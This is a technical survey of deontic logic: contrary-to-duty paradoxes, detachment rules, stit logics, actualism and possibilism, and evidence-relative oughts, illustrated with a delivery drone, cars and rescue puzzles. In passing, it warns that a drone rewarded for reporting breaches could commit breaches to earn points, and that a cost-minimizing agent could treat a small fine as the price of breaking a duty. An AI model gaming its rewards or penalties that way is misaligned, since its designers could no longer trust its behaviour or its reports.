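Furbach and colleagues ran the first three translations through their theorem prover, using a version about theft in which a person ought not to steal, does steal, ought to be punished if they steal, and ought not to be punished if they don't. The prover detected the contradiction, and it can detect the redundancies in the same way. They prefer the third translation, which is consistent and produces a duty to punish the thief. But it also implies $O(\neg \mathit{steal} \wedge \mathit{punished})$, so the person ought to be innocent and punished. The Internet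 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates this problem, known as the pragmatic oddity, with a promise that you ought to keep and also apologize for not keeping.

Dropping the principle that $t$ and $\neg t$ can't both be obligatory doesn't help much. Jones would still have two contradictory duties, which nothing in the story suggests, and in logics of this family any such pair makes everything obligatory.

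### Two detachment rules

Most logicians conclude that a conditional obligation isn't an $O$ combined with an ordinary "if". They write it with its own operator, $O(B/A)$, "it ought to be that $B$, given $A$". The question is then when we may drop the condition and conclude that $B$ ought to be the case. There are two candidate rules:

$$\text{Factual detachment:}\quad A,\ O(B/A)\ \Rightarrow\ O B$$

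$$\text{Deontic detachment:}\quad O A,\ O(B/A)\ \Rightarrow\ O B$$

Factual detachment derives duties from what is true (Jones isn't going, so he ought to keep quiet), while deontic detachment derives them from what ought to be true (Jones ought to go, so he ought to tell his neighbours). Both are reasonable ways to plan, since people do prepare for things they ought to do before they do them. But Loewer and Belzer (1983) point out in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* that no consistent extension of standard deontic logic can contain both rules, because together they bring back Chisholm's contradiction. Every repair therefore has to restrict at least one of them.

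### The best worlds where the condition holds

In Bengt Hansson's 1969 repair, which David Lewis and others developed, $O(B/A)$ means "$B$ holds in all the best worlds where $A$ holds". This is the reading that wrongly forbids serving asparagus, but it works for Chisholm's puzzle. For Jones, a suitable ranking of worlds puts "goes and tells" first, "stays and keeps quiet" next, and "goes without telling" and "stays but tells" below these. The best world overall is one where he goes. Among the worlds where he goes, the best is one where he tells, and among those where he stays, the best is one where he keeps quiet. All four of Chisholm's sentences are then true, and none follows from the others.

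This approach suits breaches because it can compare one bad situation with another. Jones also still has the duty to go when he stays at home, so $O g \wedge \neg g$ means that he has violated it. Parent considers contrary-to-duty reasoning the particular strength of preference-based logics.

The logic gives up factual detachment, so it cannot derive an unconditional duty to keep quiet from $\neg g$ and $O(\neg t/\neg g)$. It still contains $O t$, "Jones ought to tell them". Loewer and Belzer object that $O g$ therefore describes what happens in ideal worlds and may be irrelevant to what Jones ought to do in this one.

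Simply adding factual detachment can produce the wrong duty, though. Suppose Jones isn't going but his sister is, and she has asked him to say that somebody is on the way. $O(\neg t/\neg g)$ can still be true, even though the duty is reversed once the condition also includes his sister's trip and her request. A program that uses this logic for advice should put every relevant known fact into the condition, and somebody has to decide which facts are relevant.

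### Ideal and actual duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones have published a series of logics since 1997 that separate two kinds of "ought". They read $O(B/A)$ as "in any context where $A$ is fixed, $B$ is obligatory if it is possible". Factual detachment gives an *actual* obligation if $A$ is fixed only because of what the agents have decided to do, and an *ideal* obligation if $A$ is fixed whatever they decide. In both cases, it must still be possible to fulfil the obligation and possible to violate it.

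Suppose Jones has decided to stay at home but could still go. He has an ideal obligation to go and tell his neighbours, and an actual obligation to keep quiet. Ideal and actual obligations have different operators, so these two don't contradict each other. Carmo and Jones set nine requirements for a solution to the puzzle, including independence of the sentences, a way to represent violations and no pragmatic oddity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their logic meets all nine.

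The same article objects that the logic makes duties too easy to escape. As long as Jones can still go, deciding to stay at home shouldn't replace his duty to go with a duty to keep quiet. If only actual duties guide action, a drone whose planner has settled on the playground route would be guided only by duties about how to cross the playground. A designer can avoid this by treating a fact as fixed only when the agent can no longer change it, but the logic then loses much of its distinction between actual and ideal duties.

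### A mediocre grade becomes a duty

Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a more serious problem in the conditions that Carmo and Jones impose on conditional obligation. Three of them are enough to cause it:

- **(b)** Whether something is obligatory in a context depends only on the worlds in that context.
- **(f)** Whatever is obligatory in each of two contexts is obligatory in the two combined.
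- **(e)** Whatever is obligatory in a context remains obligatory in every narrower context where it is still possible.

James is taking an exam with the grades A, B, C, D and F. If his grade is A or B, it ought to be A. If it is C or D, it ought to be C. By (b), "A or C" is then obligatory in both contexts, because it means A in the first and C in the second. By (f), "A or C" is obligatory given that the grade is A, B, C or D. If James can't get an A, "A or C" is still possible, so by (e) it is obligatory given B, C or D, where it just means C. James therefore ought to get a C, although a B is available and better.

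The error is in (e). "A or C" was obligatory in the wider context only because it included A, and that duty should have lapsed when A became impossible. Under the best-worlds reading, (e) isn't valid, and James ought to get a B.

The same steps give Jones two opposite duties if his phone is broken and he can't tell anyone. "He goes and tells, or stays and keeps quiet" is obligatory both if he goes and if he stays, so by (f) it is obligatory overall. Because he can't tell anyone, (e) turns this obligation into a duty to stay at home, but (e) also preserves his original duty to go.

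Kjos-Hanssen also proves a stronger result for any system that contains (b), (e) and two more of the conditions, as the full 1997 system does. If something is obligatory and doesn't happen, everything that is still possible becomes obligatory, which is known as deontic explosion. A drone violating the playground ban would be obliged both to leave at once and to circle for an hour.

In its strongest version, the 1997 system also combines any two obligations in the same context into one, and it rules out impossible obligations. If there were two ways to be in breach, explosion would make each obligatory, and their combination would be impossible. So any model with finitely many worlds has at most one forbidden world, and the only real duty is to avoid it. Chisholm's puzzle needs at least two forbidden worlds, one where Jones stays and keeps quiet and one where he stays but tells, so the system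 can't represent the puzzle it was designed to solve. Kjos-Hanssen checked the mathematics in the proof assistant Lean.

Some versions with weaker conditions fall outside the classification, but the problem in the exam example also affects the most recent system, from 2022. Anyone who builds a reasoner on these logics should at least test it on cases with three or more ranked outcomes.

### Duties with dates

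Loewer and Belzer solve the puzzle by adding time. In their version, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother and phone to say that she is coming. Until her last chance to buy the ticket, she ought to do both. If she misses that chance, she then ought not to phone. The duty to phone and the duty not to phone hold at different times, so they are compatible.

The logic 3-D ranks whole histories, and at every moment the agent's actual duty is to bring about one of the best histories that remain possible. Both kinds of detachment are then valid with restrictions. Factual detachment requires the condition to be settled, so Arabella's mere intention not to buy a ticket doesn't cancel her duty to phone. Both rules also require the condition to be "ethically sufficient", meaning that no further fact would change whether the conclusion is obligatory. This second requirement handles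 cases like that of Jones's sister.

3-D also has a backward-looking ought for judging people, which applies the same principle to an earlier moment. After the last train has gone, Arabella has no duty to catch it, but we can still say that an hour ago she ought to have bought a ticket. Whether an unmet duty should persist in some form is a separate question about how obligations change over time.

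Dates help less when the breach and the response occur at the same time. In an example that Gupta and colleagues discuss, there ought to be no dog; if there is no dog, there ought to be no warning sign; if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign; and there is a dog. A defender of dates can reply that the dog will be there this afternoon whatever its owner does, so the owner ought to put up a sign for this afternoon. This reply is less convincing for "if you kill, kill gently", because the same act breaks the main duty and either fulfils or violates the secondary one.

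### Violated or merely defeated?

Defeasible rules offer a quicker repair. Daniel Bonevac proposed in 1998 that factual detachment should take precedence over deontic detachment when the two conflict. Because Jones isn't going, he then ought to keep quiet, and the conclusion that he ought to tell his neighbours no longer follows. Piazza and Sabatini obtain the secondary duty by requiring derived obligations to be consistent with the facts. Gupta and colleagues write the duty to go as a constraint that their program drops once it can prove that Jones hasn't gone. All three methods give an agent one clear instruction after a breach.

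Some approaches remove an obligation once the agent has violated it, as if an exception had defeated it. Gupta and colleagues say that a human would also drop the obligation. People stop trying to do what has become impossible, but they don't usually conclude that they did nothing wrong. Parent calls the disappearance of such a duty the drowning effect. Once the duty is gone, a program has nothing to check behaviour against, just as when the ban on eating with one's fingers is dropped, so it couldn't report that a fence breaks a rule against fences.

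For the drone, this would mean the program could not distinguish crossing the playground with urgent blood, which the hospital's exception allows, from crossing it to save time. It would report no duty to stay out in either case. Parent and van der Torre list violation detection as a separate inference pattern, alongside the two kinds of detachment. A program that handles only detachment can therefore give correct advice without detecting any violations.

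One remedy is to write the compensation into the norm as an ordered chain. For example, an agent must stay out of the playground; if it fails to, it must report the crossing within an hour; if it fails to report, it must pay a fine. The program moves to the next step only if the previous duty applied and the agent didn't fulfil it, so reaching a later step also shows that the agent broke the previous duty. If an exception applies, the chain doesn't start. The drawbacks are that someone has to write every step, and that an agent that minimizes costs can treat a small final fine as the price of breaking the duty.

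Parent's own logic instead computes the set of norms that each world violates. A world without a killing violates nothing, a gentle killing violates "do not kill", and a brutal killing violates both that norm and "if you kill, kill gently". One world is at least as good as another if it violates only norms that the other also violates. The ranking therefore preserves the duty not to kill and still places a gentle killing above a brutal one.

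A learning agent needs the same gradation in its penalties, which *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* reports that its method doesn't provide. Suppose an agent can do $a$, $b$ or $c$, ought to do $a$, and ought to do $b$ if it doesn't do $a$. Because it can take only one action at a time, the duty to do $a$ forbids both $b$ and $c$. The agent receives the same penalty for either and never learns to prefer $b$. Alcaraz has the agent learn a separate value for violations and compare actions on that value before considering the mission reward. Two violations can then count as worse than one, and no amount of mission reward can outweigh a violation.

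### The drone slips north

In the value-based logic of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, the agent's best policy already specifies an action for every state, including the bad ones. Their 2024 paper uses this to handle duties after a breach. The general pattern is

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: A] \wedge \neg A \rightarrow \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: X B]$$

If an agent ought to ensure $A$ and $A$ doesn't happen, the agent ought to ensure that $B$ happens next. For example, a robot ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if it isn't full, the robot ought to place an order.

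To test the pattern on the windy drone, they put a high reward on a checkpoint next to the start. The drone then has a duty to be at the checkpoint after one move with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards the playground, it ought to return to the start for a second attempt, with a probability of at least 0.6:

$$\otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: X P_{\ge 0.7}[\mathit{checkpoint}]] \wedge X\,\mathit{north} \rightarrow \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: X X P_{\ge 0.6}[\mathit{start}]]$$

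The program checks this by forcing the drone to move north and then verifying the new duty from the cell where it arrives. Trying to move back down succeeds 70% of the time, which meets the bound of 0.6. For other norms, the program looks for the successor states that would indicate a violation and checks the secondary duty in each.

This is close to Loewer and Belzer's principle with probabilities added, since the agent ought to pursue the best future that remains open. It determines what the agent ought to do in every state, and its obligations never contradict each other. It also avoids the result about James's exam. If James can't get an A and a B is the next most valuable grade, the best remaining policy is to aim for a B.

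The printed formula doesn't quite match the check, however. Obligations in this logic are the same on every history through a moment, and the formula places both of its oughts at the moment *before* the slip. From there, the best policy usually takes the drone to the checkpoint. The duty on the right would hold only if that policy also led back to the start from the checkpoint. A formula that matches the check has to move forward one step before it applies the second ought:

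$$X\big(\mathit{north} \rightarrow \otimes[\alpha\ \mathit{s\text{-}stit}: X P_{\ge 0.6}[\mathit{start}]]\big)$$

This version also shows that the original duty plays no part in the result. A drone that took off from the northern cell would have the same duty to move to the start. Neither the formula nor the state records that the drone has broken a duty. Returning to the start is a second attempt at the mission and compensates nobody. Even if the parents of the children on the playground should receive a warning, the drone has a duty to send one only if the designer has given the warning some value.

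A designer can add the missing information to the state with a label that shows whether the drone has broken the playground norm. This would turn the test grid's 16 non-hospital cells into 32 states, and separate labels for ten norms would multiply the number of states by 1,024. If the drone earned points for reporting a breach, it could gain points by committing one and then reporting it, so it is safer to keep subtracting points until it reports the breach.

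The label that marks a state of violation shouldn't also define "forbidden". John-Jules Meyer's 1988 logic of actions defines a forbidden action as one that leads to a state of violation. In that logic, a sequence that begins with a forbidden action is itself forbidden. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, as a result, once an agent has done something forbidden, every further action is forbidden too. Refraining from any given action is then also forbidden, so the explosion returns and every action is obligatory as well.

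### Is a gust of wind a violation?

By Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's own definitions, the slip north is not a violation, though they call it one. The drone's duty was to ensure a probability of at least 0.7, and it did so by choosing the right direction. The duty allows for the other 30%, which includes the gust. In the general pattern, the secondary duty depends on $\neg A$, the failure of what the agent ought to ensure. The drone formula replaces $\neg A$ with "next north", but a drone can end up in the north without having failed to ensure anything.

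Suppose instead that a badly trained drone chooses to fly north. Its chance of reaching the checkpoint falls to 0.1, so it violates its duty. It ends up in the same cell as the drone that the wind pushed there, and the checker assigns both the same obligation. That is reasonable for navigation, since the way back doesn't depend on whose fault the detour was.

The European AI Act requires an investigation when a notified body no longer meets the requirements for its role. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* argues that this is an ordinary conditional duty, not a contrary-to-duty one, because a body that later falls below the requirements hasn't violated its earlier obligation. The wind-blown drone's duty to return is also an ordinary conditional duty.

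An agent may need to compensate people for harm even when it isn't to blame. If wind causes a spill over the playground, the hospital may still owe the parents a warning and a clean-up, much as the owner of a dangerous animal may have to pay for damage that no care could have prevented. A designer therefore needs separate labels for "the drone entered the playground" and "the drone chose an action that broke its duty". The entry can trigger the warning, but an engineer correcting the policy should look for the choice, because training can't prevent entries caused by gusts when the drone already takes the best available action.

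## How obligations change with time and new information

Someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and who stays home today, presumably ought to go tomorrow. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used this example in 2021 to ask which duties carry over from one moment to the next, as distinct from whether breaching a duty creates a new one. A designer who checks a long-running agent's duties at the start needs to know which will still hold later.

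### Two patterns that fail

They studied the dominance ought, under which an agent ought to ensure whatever every undominated action guarantees. One plausible pattern is that a duty about the next moment becomes a duty at the next moment:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: X\phi] \rightarrow X \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \phi]$$

Suppose Ana's aunt is ill. On Monday evening Ana can either stay at home or take the night train, which is certain to bring her to her aunt on Tuesday.

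| History | Monday | Tuesday | Sees her aunt | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Night train | | Yes | 10 |
| $h_2$ | Stays at home | Expensive taxi | Yes | 2 |
| $h_3$ | Stays at home | Goes to work | No | 5 |

Taking the train dominates staying at home, so on Monday Ana ought to ensure that she sees her aunt on Tuesday. If we delete $h_2$ and Ana stays at home, then on Tuesday she can no longer reach her aunt. Since "ought" implies "can", she then has no duty to do so, and the first pattern fails.

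The obvious repair is to require that the agent still be able to do what it ought to have done. If an agent ought to ensure that $\phi$ eventually happens, doesn't ensure it now, but can still ensure it at the next moment, then perhaps the duty persists:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: F\phi] \wedge \neg[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: F\phi] \wedge X\Diamond[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: F\phi] \rightarrow X\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: F\phi]$$

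With $h_2$ back in the tree, Ana can still go by taxi on Tuesday. But going to work is worth 5 and the taxi only 2, so she has no duty to take it, and the second pattern fails too. If the taxi were worth 7, she would have the duty. Her duty on Tuesday depends only on the values of the histories still open.

Ana's result is reasonable if the taxi costs a month's wages, but less so if she promised to come. A designer who wants the promise to affect what Ana ought to do on Tuesday has to lower the value of $h_3$, because it is the history on which she never visits.

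### Inherited duties that nobody can break

In both counterexamples of Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, as in Ana's tree, the agent's first action is suboptimal. They therefore added a marker, $a^*$, which is true when the agent takes an undominated action. With $\Box$ for "on every history through this moment", two patterns then hold in every model:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: X\phi] \wedge a^* \rightarrow X\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: \phi]$$

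$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: F\phi] \wedge a^* \wedge \Box\neg\phi \rightarrow X\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: F\phi]$$

Their proof of the first pattern skips a step. They show that $\phi$ is true at the next moment on the history the agent is following, and conclude from this that the agent ought to ensure $\phi$ there. But a duty requires $\phi$ to be true on every history in every undominated action. The missing premise is the constraint that Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) call "no choice between undivided histories" in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*. Under this constraint, every history that passes through the next moment belongs to the action the agent has just taken. That action guaranteed $X\phi$, so $\phi$ is true there on all of these histories.

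The completed proof also shows how weak the pattern is. If $\phi$ is true on every remaining history, the agent can't break the duty it has inherited. Once Ana is on the night train, she "ought" to see her aunt on Tuesday, but only because nothing she does could now prevent it. This counts as a duty in the logic because whatever is settled is obligatory, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen adopt as the axiom $\Box A \rightarrow \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A]$. The second pattern is trivial for the same reason. If Ana's action guarantees an eventual visit and she isn't visiting yet, the visit is bound to come later.

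This happens because the dominance ought covers only what today's action guarantees, whatever the agent does afterwards. An agent who acts on such a duty has therefore fulfilled it. Suppose Ana has to walk from the station to the hospital and could turn back on the way. Taking the train no longer guarantees a visit, so on Monday she has no duty to ensure one, and no duty carries over to Tuesday.

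The strategic ought, which depends on what every optimal policy guarantees, handles this case better. If all of Ana's optimal policies take her to the hospital, she has a duty on Monday to ensure the visit. Any policy that is optimal from Tuesday onwards can complete an optimal policy that starts with the train, so it must also lead to the hospital. The duty therefore still holds on Tuesday, and she can break it by turning back. The same argument works for any strategic duty of the form $X\phi$ if the agent has acted optimally so far.

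Probabilistic duties are less durable. Suppose a drone following its best policy has an 80% chance of a good first move, after which it stays out of the playground with probability 0.9. There is a 20% chance that a gust blows it to a position from which even the best policy keeps it out with probability only 0.15. Its overall probability of staying out is $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.75$, so at the start the drone has a duty to stay out with probability at least 0.75. After the gust it no longer has that duty, although it has made no mistake. A bound on the probability for the whole flight is weaker than requiring the same bound at every moment, and a designer who wants the stronger requirement has to write it explicitly.

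### Today or tomorrow

The duty to visit today or tomorrow has the form $\phi \vee X\psi$, where $\phi$ is today's visit and $\psi$ is tomorrow's. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if the agent rules out $\phi$ while acting optimally, it ought to ensure $\psi$ at the next moment. As before, the agent's action today already guarantees that $\psi$ will happen.

They also give a version for agents that didn't act optimally, but it holds only in models where, whenever the agent rules out $\phi$ now and could guarantee $\psi$ at the next moment, every undominated action at that moment guarantees $\psi$. This condition is very nearly the conclusion they want to prove, and the proof doesn't need the original duty to visit today or tomorrow.

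The condition is more useful as a test of a designer's values. To make the obligation to visit carry over after a missed visit, the designer can check that visiting is worth more than every alternative at each moment that follows the miss. Ana's tree fails this test on Tuesday, when taking the taxi is worth less than going to work.

### When a duty becomes impossible

The rule "do not hit someone from behind" can be formalized as a duty to ensure that no collision happens or as a duty not to cause one deliberately, and only the first duty can lapse. Suppose a car approaches a queue on a wet road, and all histories without a crash are equally good and better than any history with one.

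| Stage | The car's options | Duty to ensure no collision | Duty not to cause one deliberately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Braking is certain to be safe; carrying on may lead to a crash | Holds, and carrying on breaks it | Holds, but carrying on doesn't break it |
| Late | Hard braking may avoid a crash; carrying on is certain to cause one | Has lapsed | Holds, and carrying on breaks it |
| Too late | Every action leads to a crash | Has lapsed | Holds, but nothing can break it |

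A car that carries on at the early stage, brakes hard at the late stage and still hits the queue has broken only the first duty. The car's mistake was breaking this duty, but the duty no longer applies when hard braking could still help. The second duty requires that braking, so a designer needs both. Neither requires the car to slow down when it is too late to avoid the crash. Such a requirement would need values that rank a gentle crash above a violent one.

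Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a theorem prover in the car could track which duties hold. They add that the duty not to deliberately cause a crash might need less computation, since it never lapses. A faster, lower-level controller could then avoid collisions from moment to moment.

A duty with two alternatives doesn't lapse when one of them becomes impossible. It becomes a duty to do the other:

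$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: A \vee B] \wedge \Box\neg A \rightarrow \odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: B]$$

The proof is that every undominated action guarantees "$A$ or $B$" and no history contains $A$, so every undominated action guarantees $B$. The result is often sensible. For example, if a car ought to stop or change lanes and its brakes fail, it ought to change lanes.

The same principle has an absurd consequence for right of way. Mobileye's rule that right of way is given, never taken, seems to mean that a car ought to ensure that it stays out of a junction or that everyone else gives way to it. If the car skids and can't avoid entering, the principle implies that it ought to ensure that everyone else gives way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable because a car can't control what the others do.

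They therefore adopted a formula that they describe as more passive, under which the car ought to ensure that it never proceeds if it hasn't been granted the right of way:

$$\odot[\alpha\ \mathit{cstit}: G(\neg g \rightarrow \neg p)]$$

Here $g$ means that the car has the right of way, and $p$ means that it proceeds. But "if not $g$, then not $p$" is logically the same as "not $p$, or $g$". When the car skids and $p$ is certain, this formula also implies a duty to ensure $g$, so the revision doesn't solve the problem.

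If "ought implies can", a skidding car that can't make the others give way has no duty to do so. Nor was it prohibited from taking the right of way during the skid, since it couldn't avoid doing so. In a model that derives duties from values, the prohibition lapses. The absurd duty to make the others give way appears only if a designer insists that the prohibition holds at every moment, and the rules then contradict "ought implies can". A duty not to take the right of way *deliberately* would avoid the difficulty, since a car that skids into a junction doesn't violate it.

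### Will the agent act well later?

All the valid patterns assume that the agent acts optimally. Possibilists and actualists disagree about whether we should assume this about a person's future actions when deciding what she ought to do now. The standard case, from Holly Smith (1978), appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will receive a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees and doesn't write it, the student will receive no offer. She can write the review, but if she agrees, she will choose not to.

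Possibilists say that she ought to agree, since she could write the review, and actualists say that she ought to decline, since she wouldn't.

The dispute grew out of deontic logic. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarianism is incoherent if a duty to do two things implies a duty to do each. Suppose a teacher ought to open the window and shut the door. If a duty is always the act with better results than any alternative, each act would need better results than the other. One reply was that compatible acts aren't alternatives. Another was to give each act a date, but Harold Zellner pointed out that the first act in the best sequence may not be the best act on its date if the agent won't perform the second, as in Procrastinate's case.

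Stit logic contains the principle that Castañeda used, but it avoids his contradiction because it ranks whole actions and then looks at what the best ones guarantee. The different oughts still treat Procrastinate differently. Let the three outcomes be worth 10, 6 and 0:

- **Dominance ought.** Agreeing may lead to 10 or 0, and declining leads to 6. Neither dominates the other, so she has no duty to agree or to decline.
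- **Expected ought.** Agreeing has a quality of 10, so she ought to agree, but she has no duty yet to ensure that she writes the review.
- **Strategic ought.** The only optimal policy is to agree and write the review, so she ought to ensure both.

The strategic ought is therefore fully possibilist. The expected ought is possibilist about Procrastinate's first step but implies nothing about her second, which is awkward because the second step is the only reason to take the first. An engineer can obtain an actualist ought by replacing the maximum in Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's formula for quality with the value of following the agent's actual policy. Agreeing is then worth 0, and Procrastinate ought to decline. If she would write the review with probability $p$, agreeing is worth $10p$, so she ought to agree when $p$ is above 0.6. Philosophers have also considered agents whose later choices aren't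 fixed in advance, and *Probabilism* proposes a solution to the dispute between actualism and possibilism that allows for such an open future.

Actualism seems to give Procrastinate impossible duties. She ought to say no, but she also ought to say yes and then write, since that is the best she can do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied in 1986 that she can still do everything she ought to do (quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations*, 2009). She ought to say no only because she wouldn't write if she said yes, so if she did say yes and write, she would never have had the duty to say no. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them distinguishing how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. Comparing yes with no is different from comparing whole plans. A program would need a different operator for each comparison, because under a single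 stit operator "she ought to say yes and write" implies "she ought to say yes".

Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets agents avoid incurring moral obligations. Procrastinate's own unreliability, for example, frees her from the duty to agree. A badly trained drone would likewise have lighter duties than a well-trained one, which makes actualism a poor standard for judging a design. The possibilist ought therefore suits a review of the drone's policy. But the actualist ought suits the decision an operator has to make tonight about whether to send that drone on a delivery, because that decision depends on what the drone will do, not on what a better one would do.

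### Duties and evidence

An agent can also fail to do what is best because it lacks a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes objective obligations, which depend on all the relevant facts, from subjective ones, which depend on what the agent believes or has evidence for. The miners puzzle shows how much the two can differ. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have only enough sandbags to block one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten survive; if they block the other, all ten die; and if they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and one miner dies.

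Most people would block neither shaft. Yet if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one of the two, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block a shaft. This argument uses "ought" in two senses. Objectively, the rescuers ought to block the shaft that contains the miners. On their evidence, blocking A saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so they ought to block neither. They ought to block A only if they are more than 90% sure the miners are there.

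In its MDP, the drone always knows which cell it is in and is uncertain only about the future. If its camera couldn't show whether children were in the playground, the designer would have to include the drone's beliefs in the model.

### Knowing what you ought to do

Adding a knowledge operator to Horty's logic isn't enough to separate the two oughts, as Horty showed with three puzzles about a hidden coin. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen retell them. An agent can bet that the coin is heads up, bet that it is tails up, or not bet. The payoffs are in euros:

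| Puzzle | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet | With only a knowledge operator | With a subjective ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | The agent knows it ought to bet | No duty to bet or not to bet |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | The agent doesn't know it ought not to bet | Ought not to bet |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 | The agent knows it ought to win | No duty to win |

In the first puzzle, the best action is a bet whichever side is up, so the agent "knows" that it ought to gamble, even though it could lose 5 euros that it would keep by not betting. In the third, the agent knows that it ought to win but has no way to win knowingly.

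Horty's 2019 solution is an epistemic ought that compares types of action. "Bet on heads" is the same type whether the coin is heads or tails up, and an agent that can't see the coin can choose only between types. Horty and Pacuit had added these types to stit logic in *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (2017). Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept Horty's answers but object to his formalism, because agents in his models don't know which action they are performing, and because one of the conditions on types can't be captured without infinitely many axioms.

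Their alternative, first proposed in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018), needs no action types. It groups each action with its counterparts at all the moments the agent can't tell apart. One action subjectively dominates another if it does at least as well at every such moment and the reverse isn't true. The agent subjectively ought to ensure whatever every subjectively undominated action guarantees. The agent therefore knows about any subjective duty it has and can knowingly fulfil it.

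Ramírez Abarca and Broersen made a small mistake in the third puzzle. They list not betting as undominated, but by their definition betting on heads dominates it, because that bet pays 10 or 0 and not betting always pays 0. The agent therefore has a subjective duty to bet, which is sensible when betting costs nothing. Their main conclusion, that the agent has no subjective duty to win, still holds.

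The subjective ought can't solve the miners puzzle because it doesn't use probabilities. Blocking shaft A saves all ten miners if they are in A and none if they are in B. Blocking B does the reverse, and blocking neither saves nine either way. No option dominates another, so the rescuers have no subjective duty to leave both shafts open, even though doing so is sensible.

### Acting on a false belief

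*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds an ought that uses probabilities. The agent ought to ensure any result guaranteed by all the actions with the highest expected value, calculated from its beliefs. The paper's example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless the patient's stomach is empty. The patient ate an hour before admission, but the chart is wrong about this, so the doctor gives the anaesthetic.

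A successful anaesthetic is worth 1, refusing it is worth 0, and the patient's death is worth $-1$. The doctor is 90% sure that the patient hasn't eaten. The three oughts then disagree:

- Objectively, she ought to refuse, because the patient has eaten.
- Subjectively, she has no duty either way, because each action is better in one of the situations she can't rule out.
- By her beliefs, she ought to give the anaesthetic, which has an expected value of $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$.

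Ramírez Abarca and Broersen think the last duty and her ignorance together give a good reason to excuse her. The excuse depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. With these values, she would have a duty to give the anaesthetic even if she were only 51% sure, which no hospital would accept. If death were worth $-100$, her expected value at 90% would be $-9.1$, and she ought to refuse unless she was more than 99% sure.

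Their definition also calculates the value of an action from the agent's beliefs, assuming it takes that action, so the choice can count as evidence about the past. They describe a variant in which the doctor subjectively ought to give the anaesthetic but by her beliefs ought to refuse it. This can happen only if her confidence that the patient has eaten depends on what she decides. Her decision can't change whether the patient has eaten, so the probabilities of past events should be the same for every action the agent compares.

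### An observation that changes a duty

Cignarale's deontic action model logic (2026) represents new information directly. It gives a desirability score to each of the possible worlds that an agent can't tell apart. An action, such as telling somebody a fact, removes the worlds that don't fit it. The action's expected deontic value is the average desirability of the worlds that the agent still considers possible afterwards. An agent ought to perform an action if no alternative has a higher average. In the miners puzzle, the average is 5 for blocking either shaft and 9 for blocking neither, so the rescuers ought to block neither.

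In another of Cignarale's examples, Alice has to treat a patient with one of two drugs. The first almost always works, but never for patients who are allergic to it. The second works for 40% of patients, allergic or not. Alice doesn't know that her patient is allergic, but her colleague Bethany does.

| What Alice knows | Value of the first drug | Value of the second drug | Alice's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
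| Nothing about the allergy | $(100 + 0)/2 = 50$ | 40 | Give the first drug |
| The patient is allergic | 0 | 40 | Give the second drug |

What Bethany says changes only the duty based on Alice's evidence. The patient's condition is the same, and objectively Alice ought to have given the second drug all along. The calculation treats every world as equally likely, which amounts to a 50% chance of an allergy. With a more realistic 5%, the first drug would be worth 95 before Bethany says anything. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would also let weaker evidence change a duty. For example, a test result that raised the chance of an allergy above 60% would change Alice's.

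One of the published axioms needs a correction before anyone builds a theorem prover on it. In the logic, $O_i(\alpha \mid \phi)$ means that $\alpha$ is a best action for agent $i$ and $\phi$ holds after it. The axiom states that $O_i(\alpha \mid \neg\phi)$ is true whenever $\alpha$ is possible and $O_i(\alpha \mid \phi)$ is false. But $O_i(\alpha \mid \phi)$ is also false when $\alpha$ is not a best action. A prover could therefore derive a duty to block shaft A under one condition from the fact that the rescuers have no duty to block it under the opposite condition. Requiring that $\alpha$ also be a best action fixes the axiom.

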